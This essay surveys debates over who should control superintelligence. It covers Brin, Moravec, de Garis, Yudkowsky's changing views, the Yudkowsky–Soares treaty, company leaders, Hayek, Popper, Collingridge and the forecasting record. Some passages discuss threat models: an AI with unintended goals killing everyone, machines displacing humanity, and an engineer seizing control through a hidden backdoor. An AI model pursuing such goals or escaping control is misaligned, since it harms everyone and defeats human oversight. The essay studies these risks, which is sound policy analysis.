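The novelist and physicist David Brin, who also commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, thought no person or machine should have control without rivals to check it. He argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets work because people can see what others are doing and hold them to account. In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, he applied this to AI, arguing that AI systems should have separate, registered identities so that they could compete and have reasons to report one another's misconduct.

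More reached a similar view because he expected a superintelligence to depend on other people, which would keep it within the same economy and laws as everyone else. In his principles for the Extropians, he favoured decentralised power and the rule of law over central control.

Both proposals require rivals to stay reasonably close to the leader. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that people who get a useful technology early are more likely to get the next one early too. If the technology advances faster than it spreads, the gap between them and everyone else grows.

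The growth equation from the previous section can show when this happens. Suppose two developers have identical AI programmes, but one started a year earlier. Under plain exponential growth (k = 1, c = 0.1), the leader's AI stays about 10 percent more intelligent than the follower's. With k = 1.5, it is about 20 percent more intelligent in year 10, four times as intelligent in year 19 and over a hundred times as intelligent shortly before year 20. With k = 0.5, the follower gradually catches up. An intelligence explosion would therefore make it much harder to spread power out, unless the follower can copy or steal the leader's work.

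Even if rivals kept up, spreading power would spread dangerous abilities too. Brin recognised this in 1998, when he warned that the means of mass destruction were reaching more and more groups and individuals. He hoped that wisdom would spread as fast.

### Let the machines inherit the world

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought people should eventually hand control of the future to intelligent machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described these machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes. They would support people for a while, as grown children support their parents, and then go their own way. In *Robot* (1999), he expected people to live comfortably on taxes paid by fully automated companies, and he wanted laws to keep those companies well behaved.

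Parents usually choose to have children, but most people would have no say in whether anyone built these successors. The machines also might not carry on anything people care about, because they could be far more capable than their makers and still have no interest in art, friendship or knowledge for its own sake.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains, expected people to fight over this choice. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He predicted that "Cosmists", who want to build them, would clash with "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk human extinction. "Cyborgists" would try to become artilects themselves. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines existed, because afterwards they could not win. De Garis expected the war late this century and thought it would kill billions,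 but he still leaned towards the Cosmists.

He estimated the death toll partly by extending the trend in deaths from past major wars, which is weak evidence about a war over AI. But anyone who thinks a machine would kill everyone has a reason to attack its builders before they finish, as later proposals for a ban show.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky moved away from his 2000 position in stages, and he changed his mind about building AI long before he did about government bans. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his early views to his childhood. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky grew up seeing history as a long fight by scientists and engineers against the opponents of vaccines and steam engines.

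His doubts began in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnology. Others imagined walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond would not stop a nuclear weapon, and he realised for the first time that humanity might go extinct. This barely affected his plans. He already wanted to build AI as fast as possible, and now his reason was to finish before nanotechnology arrived. He later saw this as a mistake, because he had found a new reason for an old conclusion instead of rethinking it.

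By 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky had accepted that a superintelligence might not be kind unless its designers made it so, and he was working on the theory of Friendly AI. He kept working toward building a superintelligence, and later wrote that at the time he could not yet imagine failing.

That changed in late 2002, when Yudkowsky, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed him and everyone else. He decided not to go ahead until he knew it was safe. He wrote that people have many clever arguments for stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, but the arguments have no effect on the mine.

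This reversed his argument from human fallibility. In 2000, he had argued for letting every technology proceed because people didn't know what the future needed. After 2002, he opposed building an AI without knowing how to make it safe.

He also stopped accepting competition as a reason to hurry. Other researchers told him that if he delayed to work on safety, somebody who cared less about it would build self-improving AI first. He suspected that they could vividly imagine losing a race but not killing six billion people by mistake. Being the most careful project would not help if it was still not careful enough.

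Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on the essay. He expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited would probably not be first or affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness is part of an AI's design, not a component to add later. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in finishing sooner if the result is bad. This is a good reason for a careful group not to build a dangerous AI, but a careless group could still build one.

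Governments might have stopped the careless group, but Yudkowsky still did not want their help. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to make them pursue their owners' goals, such as profit or military power. He thought only a public movement and a regulator could make the owners protect everyone's interests.

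In an emailed reply, Yudkowsky (2003) called the conflict over values pointless. He argued that anyone skilled enough to give an AI chosen values could give it values that represented all of humanity, and that anyone less skilled would probably destroy the world by accident. He did not think officials could tell whether an AI was safe by inspecting its design. He also said he could not write rules that would protect a researcher who did not understand enough to write them unaided.

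Hibbard predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, and he was right about the ownership. He also predicted that the dangerous ones would form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky worried that people with enormous computing power might create AI by brute force, without understanding it, a danger that has also become more pressing.

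For years afterwards he still preferred research to politics. In 2008 he thought raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

### Ban it everywhere

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for that global political change himself in a *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that everyone would die if development continued and told governments to "shut it all down". His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case at length. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that one with other goals would end up killing everyone.

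If they are right, it does not matter who builds self-improving AI. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an answer on the If Anyone Builds It book website, rejects even a single project run by all countries together. It compares such a project to an international team of alchemists, which could no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist could.

Their sample treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that many. The treaty would also require any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility where an international agency could monitor it.

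The two limits reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 calculations, so a small secret cluster could not easily complete a forbidden training run. But if researchers learned to produce the same AI with a tenth of the computation, the same cluster could finish in about ten weeks. For this reason Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better methods, as they explain in *Chapter 13* of their online answers.

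Yudkowsky's case for a treaty can be reconciled with his old doubts about regulators. He thought officials could not judge whether an AI had good values, as Hibbard's proposal would have required. Inspectors under the treaty would mostly count chips and calculations. He and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that a ban need not be very invasive now, because advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They warn that this may change within ten years if chips and methods keep improving.

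Yudkowsky and Soares also answer two of Yudkowsky's other reasons for Nonsuppression. They respond to the worry about rogue developers in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, arguing that no government would race to build something it knew would kill its own people. They propose monitoring governments that disagree and using military force against them as a last resort. In 2000 Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons to argue that stopping development was suicidal, but he and Soares now cite them as evidence that countries can control a dangerous technology.

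But the nuclear record is not good enough for their purposes. Their notes list India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as countries that acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty. The world survived those failures, but they think it would not survive one unauthorised superintelligence. Enforcement could also start the kind of war de Garis predicted. When the *Time* essay appeared, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was alarmed that Yudkowsky wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers.

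In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the worry about spreading technophobia by saying that governments regulate most technologies far too much, including medicines, housing and nuclear power. They want to keep existing chatbots, allow specialised medical AI and speed up research in other fields. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they call AI an exception because its developers are risking the whole species, not just their customers or neighbours. However, the head of their proposed agency could tighten the limits on AI immediately in an emergency, for thirty days at a time unless its council approved an extension. Yudkowsky in 2000 would probably have thought that power dangerous.

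He has not answered his own argument about rival suppressors as directly. That argument became much weaker when he stopped believing that any group would gain from superintelligence, because a truce that lets everyone build it is useless if any builder would kill everyone. He has also kept part of the old alliance, since he and Soares still support human intelligence enhancement, which Vinge counted as a route to the singularity. They object to one way of creating greater-than-human intelligence, not to the goal.

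The weakest part of the plan is that governments have to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. The two admit that a reckless leader might go ahead if he believed it had a 95 percent chance of bringing great power and only a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Many AI experts put the risk closer to 5 percent than to near-certainty. A reviewer for Lawfare argued that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

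Even a smaller risk could justify preparing for a halt. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal to postpone superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. The paper considers what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent, and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, therefore asked Canadian parliamentarians for an "off-switch", the technical and legal ability to restrict advanced AI if governments later decide to. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also makes a strong case for building this ability, but treats the feasibility and desirability of using it in practice as a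 hard question.

### What the heads of AI companies want

The leaders of the largest AI companies combine parts of these positions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) by saying that "the takeoff has started", though he expected it to feel gradual to the people living through it. He wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem first, which means getting AI to pursue what people really want over the long term. He then wanted superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country had too much of it. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society.

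Altman orders his priorities much as Yudkowsky did after 2001, and like Brin and More, he wants to spread power. But Yudkowsky decided in 2002 not to build AI until he knew how to make it safe, while OpenAI builds more powerful AI as it works on safety. Altman also left open how society would set the limits, or enforce them on a company ahead of everybody else.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cares more about which countries lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies stay ahead in AI and use its lead to draw other countries in. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues point out in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that winning such a race might not keep a democracy safe. Anyone who controlled a superintelligence could ignore courts and elections, and a single engineer might gain control through a hidden backdoor.

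Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2025 that everyone should have a "personal superintelligence", and criticised others in the industry for wanting to direct the technology centrally. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. It has promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities while advancing both as fast as possible. Elon Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and founded his own AI company the same year.

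So all of them are building the technology, whatever they think of the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25 percent. People who accept odds like these and keep building need to believe that they improve the odds by taking part, usually because they expect a rival to do worse. Yudkowsky rejected that argument as a reason to build in 2002.

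### Does timing decide who should control it?

The advocates do not divide into those who expect superintelligence soon and favour emergency measures, and those who expect it late and would leave it to markets.

| Who | When they expected it | Speed of takeoff | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Soon | Fast | Nobody; build it quickly |
| Yudkowsky, 2003 | Soon | Fast | Designers who have solved friendliness |
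| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No date, possibly soon | Fast | Nobody; ban it |
| Altman, 2025 | Soon | Slow | Companies and users, within limits set by society |
| Moravec, 1999 | Around 2040 | Slow | Eventually, the machines |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 to 2045 | Slow | People merged with machines |
| More, 1998 | No date | Slow | Many parties, under markets and law |

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky predicted that his institute would build superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. He expected a fast takeoff both before and after he changed his mind in 2002, but afterward he was far less confident that the result would be good.

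In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, David Wood takes the possibility of AGI by 2030 seriously but thinks it is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2050. He still wants public institutions to start steering it at once, because persuading powerful organisations to change could take decades.

The timing of takeoff affects which plans are practical. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late for a takeoff next year, and rivals cannot keep each other in check if one of them pulls far ahead in a month. But the choice among the remaining plans depends on how hard alignment is, how far governments can be trusted, and whether it matters that humans stay in charge.

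Amadori and colleagues sort views about AI into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence controls it and can overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control and probably dies out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or all of human work, but countries and economies continue in recognisable forms.

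The scheme adds control by one victorious state, a position that the early singularity advocates mostly neglected. Its supporters expect self-improvement to make a small lead permanent. The growth equation shows that this requires more than exponential growth.

The doctrines are less useful for showing what people want. Moravec's forecast that machines will displace humanity fits the extinction doctrine, but he welcomed that outcome. Kurzweil fits none of the three doctrines, because he expects superintelligence to transform everything without producing a single winner or causing human extinction. In 2000, Yudkowsky thought extinction was possible but still wanted to hurry.

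Company leaders are also hard to classify. Amadori and colleagues put Altman and Amodei under replacement because their essays describe a world that keeps its basic political and economic order, even though both expect dramatic progress within a few years. But they also cite Amodei under dominance, for the strategy of keeping democracies ahead, and under extinction, for his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. Amodei's plans seem to depend on all three being possible, since he is trying to win a race, avoid a disaster and prepare for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

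## Can planners know enough to do better than markets?

Most plans for controlling AI require someone to judge which technologies are dangerous and what to do about them. Friedrich Hayek, the economist who influenced the Extropians, thought governments greatly overestimate how much they can know. He was writing about factories and raw materials, but early singularity advocates used his argument as a reason to leave technology to markets. The philosopher Karl Popper and David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, also gave reasons to doubt that anyone can foresee inventions or their effects.

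### Hayek and the price of tin

In the first half of the twentieth century, many economists thought a government could collect the facts about an economy and calculate the best use of every resource. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that nobody has all the facts and each person knows only a few. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. This knowledge changes daily, and officials who add it up into statistics lose the details that made it useful.

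Hayek's best-known example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way, existing users have to manage with less. They don't need to know which happened, because the price rises and each of them can decide whether tin is still worth buying.

A made-up example shows what the price does. Three companies each use 100 tonnes of tin a year, and a mine that supplied 100 of those 300 tonnes closes. All three could use a substitute, which would cost the can maker $23 for each kilogram of tin replaced, the ornament maker $27 and the solder maker $40. As they compete for the remaining tin, its price rises to just over $23 a kilogram. The can maker then switches to its substitute at a cost of $2.3 million a year, which ends the shortage.

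A planner who did not know these costs might order each company to cut its use of tin by a third. The substitutes would then cost $3 million. To match the result of market pricing, the planner would have to find out every company's costs, which each company would have a reason to exaggerate. If the can maker switches to aluminium, the price of aluminium also rises, and its other users economise too. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people could move in the right direction when hardly any of them knew why.

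Hayek wanted many people to plan separately, each using what they knew, instead of one authority planning for everyone. He also admitted that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to judge scientific questions, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. That concession matters for AI because a shipper's local knowledge does not help much in working out whether a machine will pursue the goals its designers intended.

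In his later books, Hayek extended the argument from economies to whole societies. He thought law, morals and language had grown through long trial and error, so they contained more experience than any designer could have. He called the opposing belief, that people should design institutions for chosen ends, "constructivistic rationalism". *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (1982) attributes part of the appeal of this belief to the success of the physical sciences, which made control and exact prediction look possible everywhere. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said policymakers should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape the result.

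### Popper on predicting discoveries

Popper attacked "historicism", the belief that history follows laws that reveal where it is going. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
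4. So there can be no theory of history that supports predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. Historicists are therefore aiming at something impossible.

The second step needs the most defence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it. For example, a forecaster who could write out the next century's physics would already have discovered it.

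Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes predict an invention without knowing how it will work. In 1961 American engineers had good reason to expect a Moon landing, although they had not yet settled how to do it. In 1965 Good gave reasons to expect an ultraintelligent machine without knowing how to build one. Popper's conclusion was narrower than his five steps suggest. In the book's preface, he allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and ruled out only those that new knowledge could upset. But new knowledge could upset almost any prediction about self-improving AI.

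Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. Moore's law is a trend in this sense, despite its name. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, but societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper's argument therefore counts as much against Kurzweil's dated forecasts and Worley's claim that the singularity is inevitable as it does against a government's fifty-year plan.

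Popper most feared "utopian engineers", planners who try to remodel a whole society from a blueprint. Such large changes have many unexpected effects, so the planners end up improvising. They also change so much at once that they cannot tell what caused what, and they tend to silence the critics who could tell them what is going wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Soviet collective farming as an example, under which food production collapsed and some 10 million people died.

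Popper still wanted governments to act. He favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which they change one institution at a time to address a specific problem, such as unemployment or disease, then watch the results and make corrections.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge took up Popper's ideas in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what needs changing. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him as saying that by the time they know, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

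Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but Collingridge thought nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

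Leaded petrol is a less clear example than it looks, because people had useful knowledge early enough and failed to act on it. Public-health experts, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned about it in 1925, shortly after it went on sale. Governments let sales continue, partly because they trusted other experts. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe how one leading authority on lead, Kehoe, came to set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge himself worried about one expert dominating in this way.

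Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He wanted people to make technological decisions "corrigible", meaning that they could discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. That favours keeping several options open and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. He studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. All had features that made mistakes slow and costly to correct, such as long construction times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure.

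Only some decisions to release an AI model can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, but not after publishing the weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. Withdrawing a model also gets harder as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on it.

Croy objected that Collingridge had gone too far in rejecting prediction. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and people who know nothing about the future cannot tell whether it is worth paying for. Suppose a design that is easy to reverse costs an extra $10 million and would save $200 million if the technology proved harmful. The extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 5 percent. Planners therefore need a rough idea of how likely and how large the harm is, though they do not have to know what it will be. Croy thought they often have one, because few technologies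 are as unfamiliar as the car was in 1908. By 1990, for example, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of cars.

### How spontaneous order reached the Extropians

Max More brought Hayek's ideas to people already discussing the singularity. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) told other transhumanists that anyone hoping to remake the human condition should accept some constraints on how they did it, and he proposed spontaneous order as one of them.

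Max More thought deliberate design had its place, since nobody can write an essay by waiting for their thoughts to organise themselves. But he thought a society works best as a spontaneous order containing many smaller designed orders, such as companies. He argued that much business knowledge is tacit, so an entrepreneur who wanted to help a planner might be unable to explain what she does. Nor did he think official statistics could replace that knowledge, because governments revise them after publication, and by then the economy has changed. He compared socialists to people who believe in a creator, since both see a complex order and assume that somebody must have designed it.

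By 1996 spontaneous order was one of the group's five official principles. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) dismissed "central control by self-proclaimed experts" and claimed that prices contain more information than any organisation could gather. The same document described the singularity as a time of change so rapid that people today cannot accurately foresee life beyond it.

Some people who wanted to redesign human beings thought nobody knew enough to redesign an economy. To reconcile these views, More insisted that each person should make such changes only to themselves, and at their own risk. This rule works well for someone who takes an experimental drug to live longer, but it doesn't cover someone who builds a superintelligence, because everybody else has to live with the result.

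The AI researcher Ben Goertzel soon challenged the principle on the group's email list. In July 1996 he pointed out that a complex economy may have many stable arrangements, and asked why the one it settles into should be the best. Collingridge's work suggests it might not be, since a technology can become hard to replace just because others have adapted to it.

In August, More acknowledged that spontaneous processes can produce results hostile to spontaneous order, and gave governments as an example. When he suggested using the term more narrowly, another member, Sarah Marr, asked whether he was defining it by what Extropians happened to like. If only good outcomes count as spontaneous order, nobody can find a case where it failed.

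That month More decided to drop it from the principles. He wrote that most people found the idea hard to understand, and that some might think Extropians approved of every spontaneous order. The next version, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), replaced it with "Open Society", Popper's term for a society that lets people criticise and change their institutions.

### Can anyone see past the singularity?

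Vinge's version of the argument from ignorance is more extreme than Hayek's or Popper's. Hayek thought knowledge was too scattered for a planner to collect, and Popper thought some of it did not exist yet. Vinge's "opaque wall across the future" might hide things that people could never understand.

Bostrom gave two replies in 1998. The first was that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they could not tell how their actions would affect it, and so would have no reason to try for a good singularity. This shows that Vinge could not consistently believe in a total barrier to knowledge and also tell people to choose the initial conditions carefully. It does not prove that he was wrong about the barrier, which could exist even though its implications are discouraging.

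Bostrom's second reply was that some important things are predictable. People will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and it will have the power to make the world fit those values. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make park benches would turn as much matter as possible into them. Anyone who wants to predict the future should therefore find out what the builders of superintelligence will value. Similarly, spectators who could not predict Deep Blue's moves still knew that it would try to checkmate its opponent, because its programmers had built it to do that.

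Bostrom noted that his prediction fails if the builders make a serious mistake and the machine ends up with values other than theirs. If such a mistake is as likely as Yudkowsky came to believe, the builders' values are little help in predicting what the machine will do, although the danger is predictable.

Bostrom later described a different problem for planners, which he called "crucial considerations". These are facts or arguments that would reverse a person's view of what to do, not just adjust it. In a 2014 talk he compared this to a hiker who carefully corrects her course by compass, then notices that the magnet has come loose and her readings were useless.

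Policies on AI can have the same problem. Slowing the production of AI chips seems to give safety researchers more time, but if other researchers keep improving AI software in the meantime, progress may be more sudden when the chips arrive. A longer delay might still be worthwhile if governments used it to agree on safeguards.

Missing a few considerations could make a planner's decisions little better than chance. Suppose she makes the right decision based on everything she knows, but each consideration she has missed has an independent 20 percent chance of reversing the correct answer. If she has missed one, she is right 80 percent of the time. If she has missed two, she is right 68 percent of the time, since two reversals cancel out. With five, she is right only 54 percent of the time. Bostrom advised looking for more of these considerations and avoiding hasty actions that nobody can undo.

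### Does ignorance favour the market?

These ideas combine into an argument against collective direction:

1. To direct a technology well, people have to foresee its effects in detail.
2. They cannot do this while the technology is still easy to change.
3. Markets make better use of what people do know than any central authority could.
4. Societies should therefore leave technology to markets.

People need detailed foresight only to make detailed plans. A government that decided now which AI systems each industry should use in 2050 would almost certainly choose badly, because the best ones will depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Setting limits takes less information, just as a town can set a speed limit without knowing where drivers are going.

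Hayek accepted many rules of this kind. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a competitive economy was compatible with bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours. The economist Peter Boettke, in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, argues that economists from Adam Smith to John Stuart Mill always saw law and politics as part of the background economic life needs. Hayek distrusted officials deciding case by case. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose partly meets his standard. Its limit on training runs would apply to everyone, and inspectors could check it without knowing much about any particular project. But someone has to choose the limit, and the agency's emergency power to tighten the limits is the sort of discretion that worried Hayek.

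People can also foresee some dangers early, even if they miss the details. When Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, he added that people would benefit only if the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not foresee that companies would train AI on text from the internet, but he identified the control problem decades before anyone could build such a machine. Forecasters also make many mistakes, so some of the dangers they warn about will never arrive.

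The case for markets is strongest for goods like tin, where buyers and sellers have the relevant knowledge and bear most of the costs. Prices cannot reflect knowledge that nobody has, and they leave out harm to people outside the deal. Hayek gave factory smoke and deforestation as examples of such harm, and thought governments had to find some substitute for the price mechanism in these cases. Max More hoped that property rights would solve the problem by letting victims demand compensation.

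Compensation cannot work for extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could release an AI with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If its owners think only about their investment, the expected cost is $10 billion. If a human life is worth even $1 million, much less than American regulators assume, the expected cost to the world's eight billion people is $80 trillion. The owners would count only 1/8,000 of that cost. They would presumably care about their own lives too, but that would barely change the total. Insurance would not help either, because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could cover extinction for free.

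Governments can sometimes set a limit and still use the knowledge reflected in market prices. In 1990 the United States capped the total sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, that many power plants could release, and let the plants trade permits. Officials did not need to know what it would cost each plant to cut pollution, because the plants that could do it cheaply made larger cuts and sold their spare permits to the others. This approach would be harder to apply to the risk of extinction from AI, because one careless project could be enough to cause it.

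Even if planners know very little, leaving technology to markets may not be best. In *Hayek and Popper on ignorance and intervention*, Kerstenetzky (2007) compares Hayek's view that ignorance is a reason for governments to hold back with Popper's view that it can be a reason to act, and finds Popper's more coherent. Companies also have limited knowledge, and the overlooked considerations that can make a ban backfire can also make building the technology a mistake. This weakens the argument Yudkowsky made in 2000, when he cited human fallibility as a reason against suppressing technology even as he tried to speed up AI.

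A company that builds superintelligence to end poverty, disease and death is also attempting something close to what Popper called utopian engineering. It would change the whole of society at once, with effects nobody could predict. Being private does not give it more knowledge than a government would have.

Hayek's supporters have a good answer to some of this, which is that markets correct mistakes faster than governments do, because a company with a bad idea loses money and closes, while a bad law may last for decades. For most technologies this is a strong reason to prefer many small experiments to one large plan. But Hayek's markets, Popper's reforms and Collingridge's corrigible technologies all depend on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. If the first serious mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, people have to set limits before they have seen any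 damage, and on weaker evidence than they would normally accept.

Those limits may turn out to be unnecessary. Unlike an extinction, a rule can be reversed, but repeal would not help patients who had died waiting for a treatment that AI could have found sooner. The agency enforcing the rule might also resist giving up its powers. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it would be easier to correct, and they could revise it as they learned more about the technology.

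## How well have people and markets foreseen technological change?

The argument for leaving technology to markets depends on two claims, that people are bad at foreseeing technology's effects and that markets do better. Researchers can partly test both claims by collecting dated forecasts and scoring them later.

Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

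### Experts on politics and economics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of small forecasting tournaments from 1984 to 2003. His *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, made 28,000 predictions. They divided ten points among three possible outcomes, according to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*. One question asked whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. Most questions looked one to five years ahead.

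The experts were often only slightly more accurate than someone who gave all three outcomes equal odds. They did better than undergraduates but worse than simple rules, such as predicting that the recent past would continue. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. The best forecasters were "foxes", who combined many small pieces of knowledge and changed their minds easily. "Hedgehogs" did worse. They applied one big idea to everything, as people do when they derive the whole future from a single exponential curve.

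Journalists often reported that the experts had done no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock says he did not find this. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also cites economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the study was too hard on experts. Tetlock left out easy questions, which experts would have answered correctly, so his results show how they do on questions that are hard even for them.

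### Forecasters who stay good

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a larger tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about world events between a month and a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10 and 90 percent.

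The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them in probability, and each year put the most accurate 2 percent into teams of "superforecasters". About 70 percent of superforecasters kept that rank the following year, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected from luck alone. They were also more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary volunteers were 100 days before.

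*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* credits the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with beating intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. This is more cautious than the popular claim that superforecasters beat the analysts. The method gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the average away from 50 percent. The analysts' forecasts came from a thinly traded internal market, so part of the gap may reflect how each side combined its forecasts.

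### Forecasts over 25 years

Most decisions about technology need forecasts that look further ahead than a year. Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for much longer forecasts, which he could score in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether 40 borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

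| Topic | Years ahead | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters | Always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score of someone who knew in advance how often such changes would happen, but not where. Nuclear specialists beat that score even over 25 years. On average, they gave the countries that acquired nuclear weapons a 72 percent chance of doing so, and the rest 9 percent. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else.

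Tetlock and colleagues interpret this cautiously. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status. The forecasters were also predicting which countries would build a weapon that already existed, which is easier than predicting an invention.

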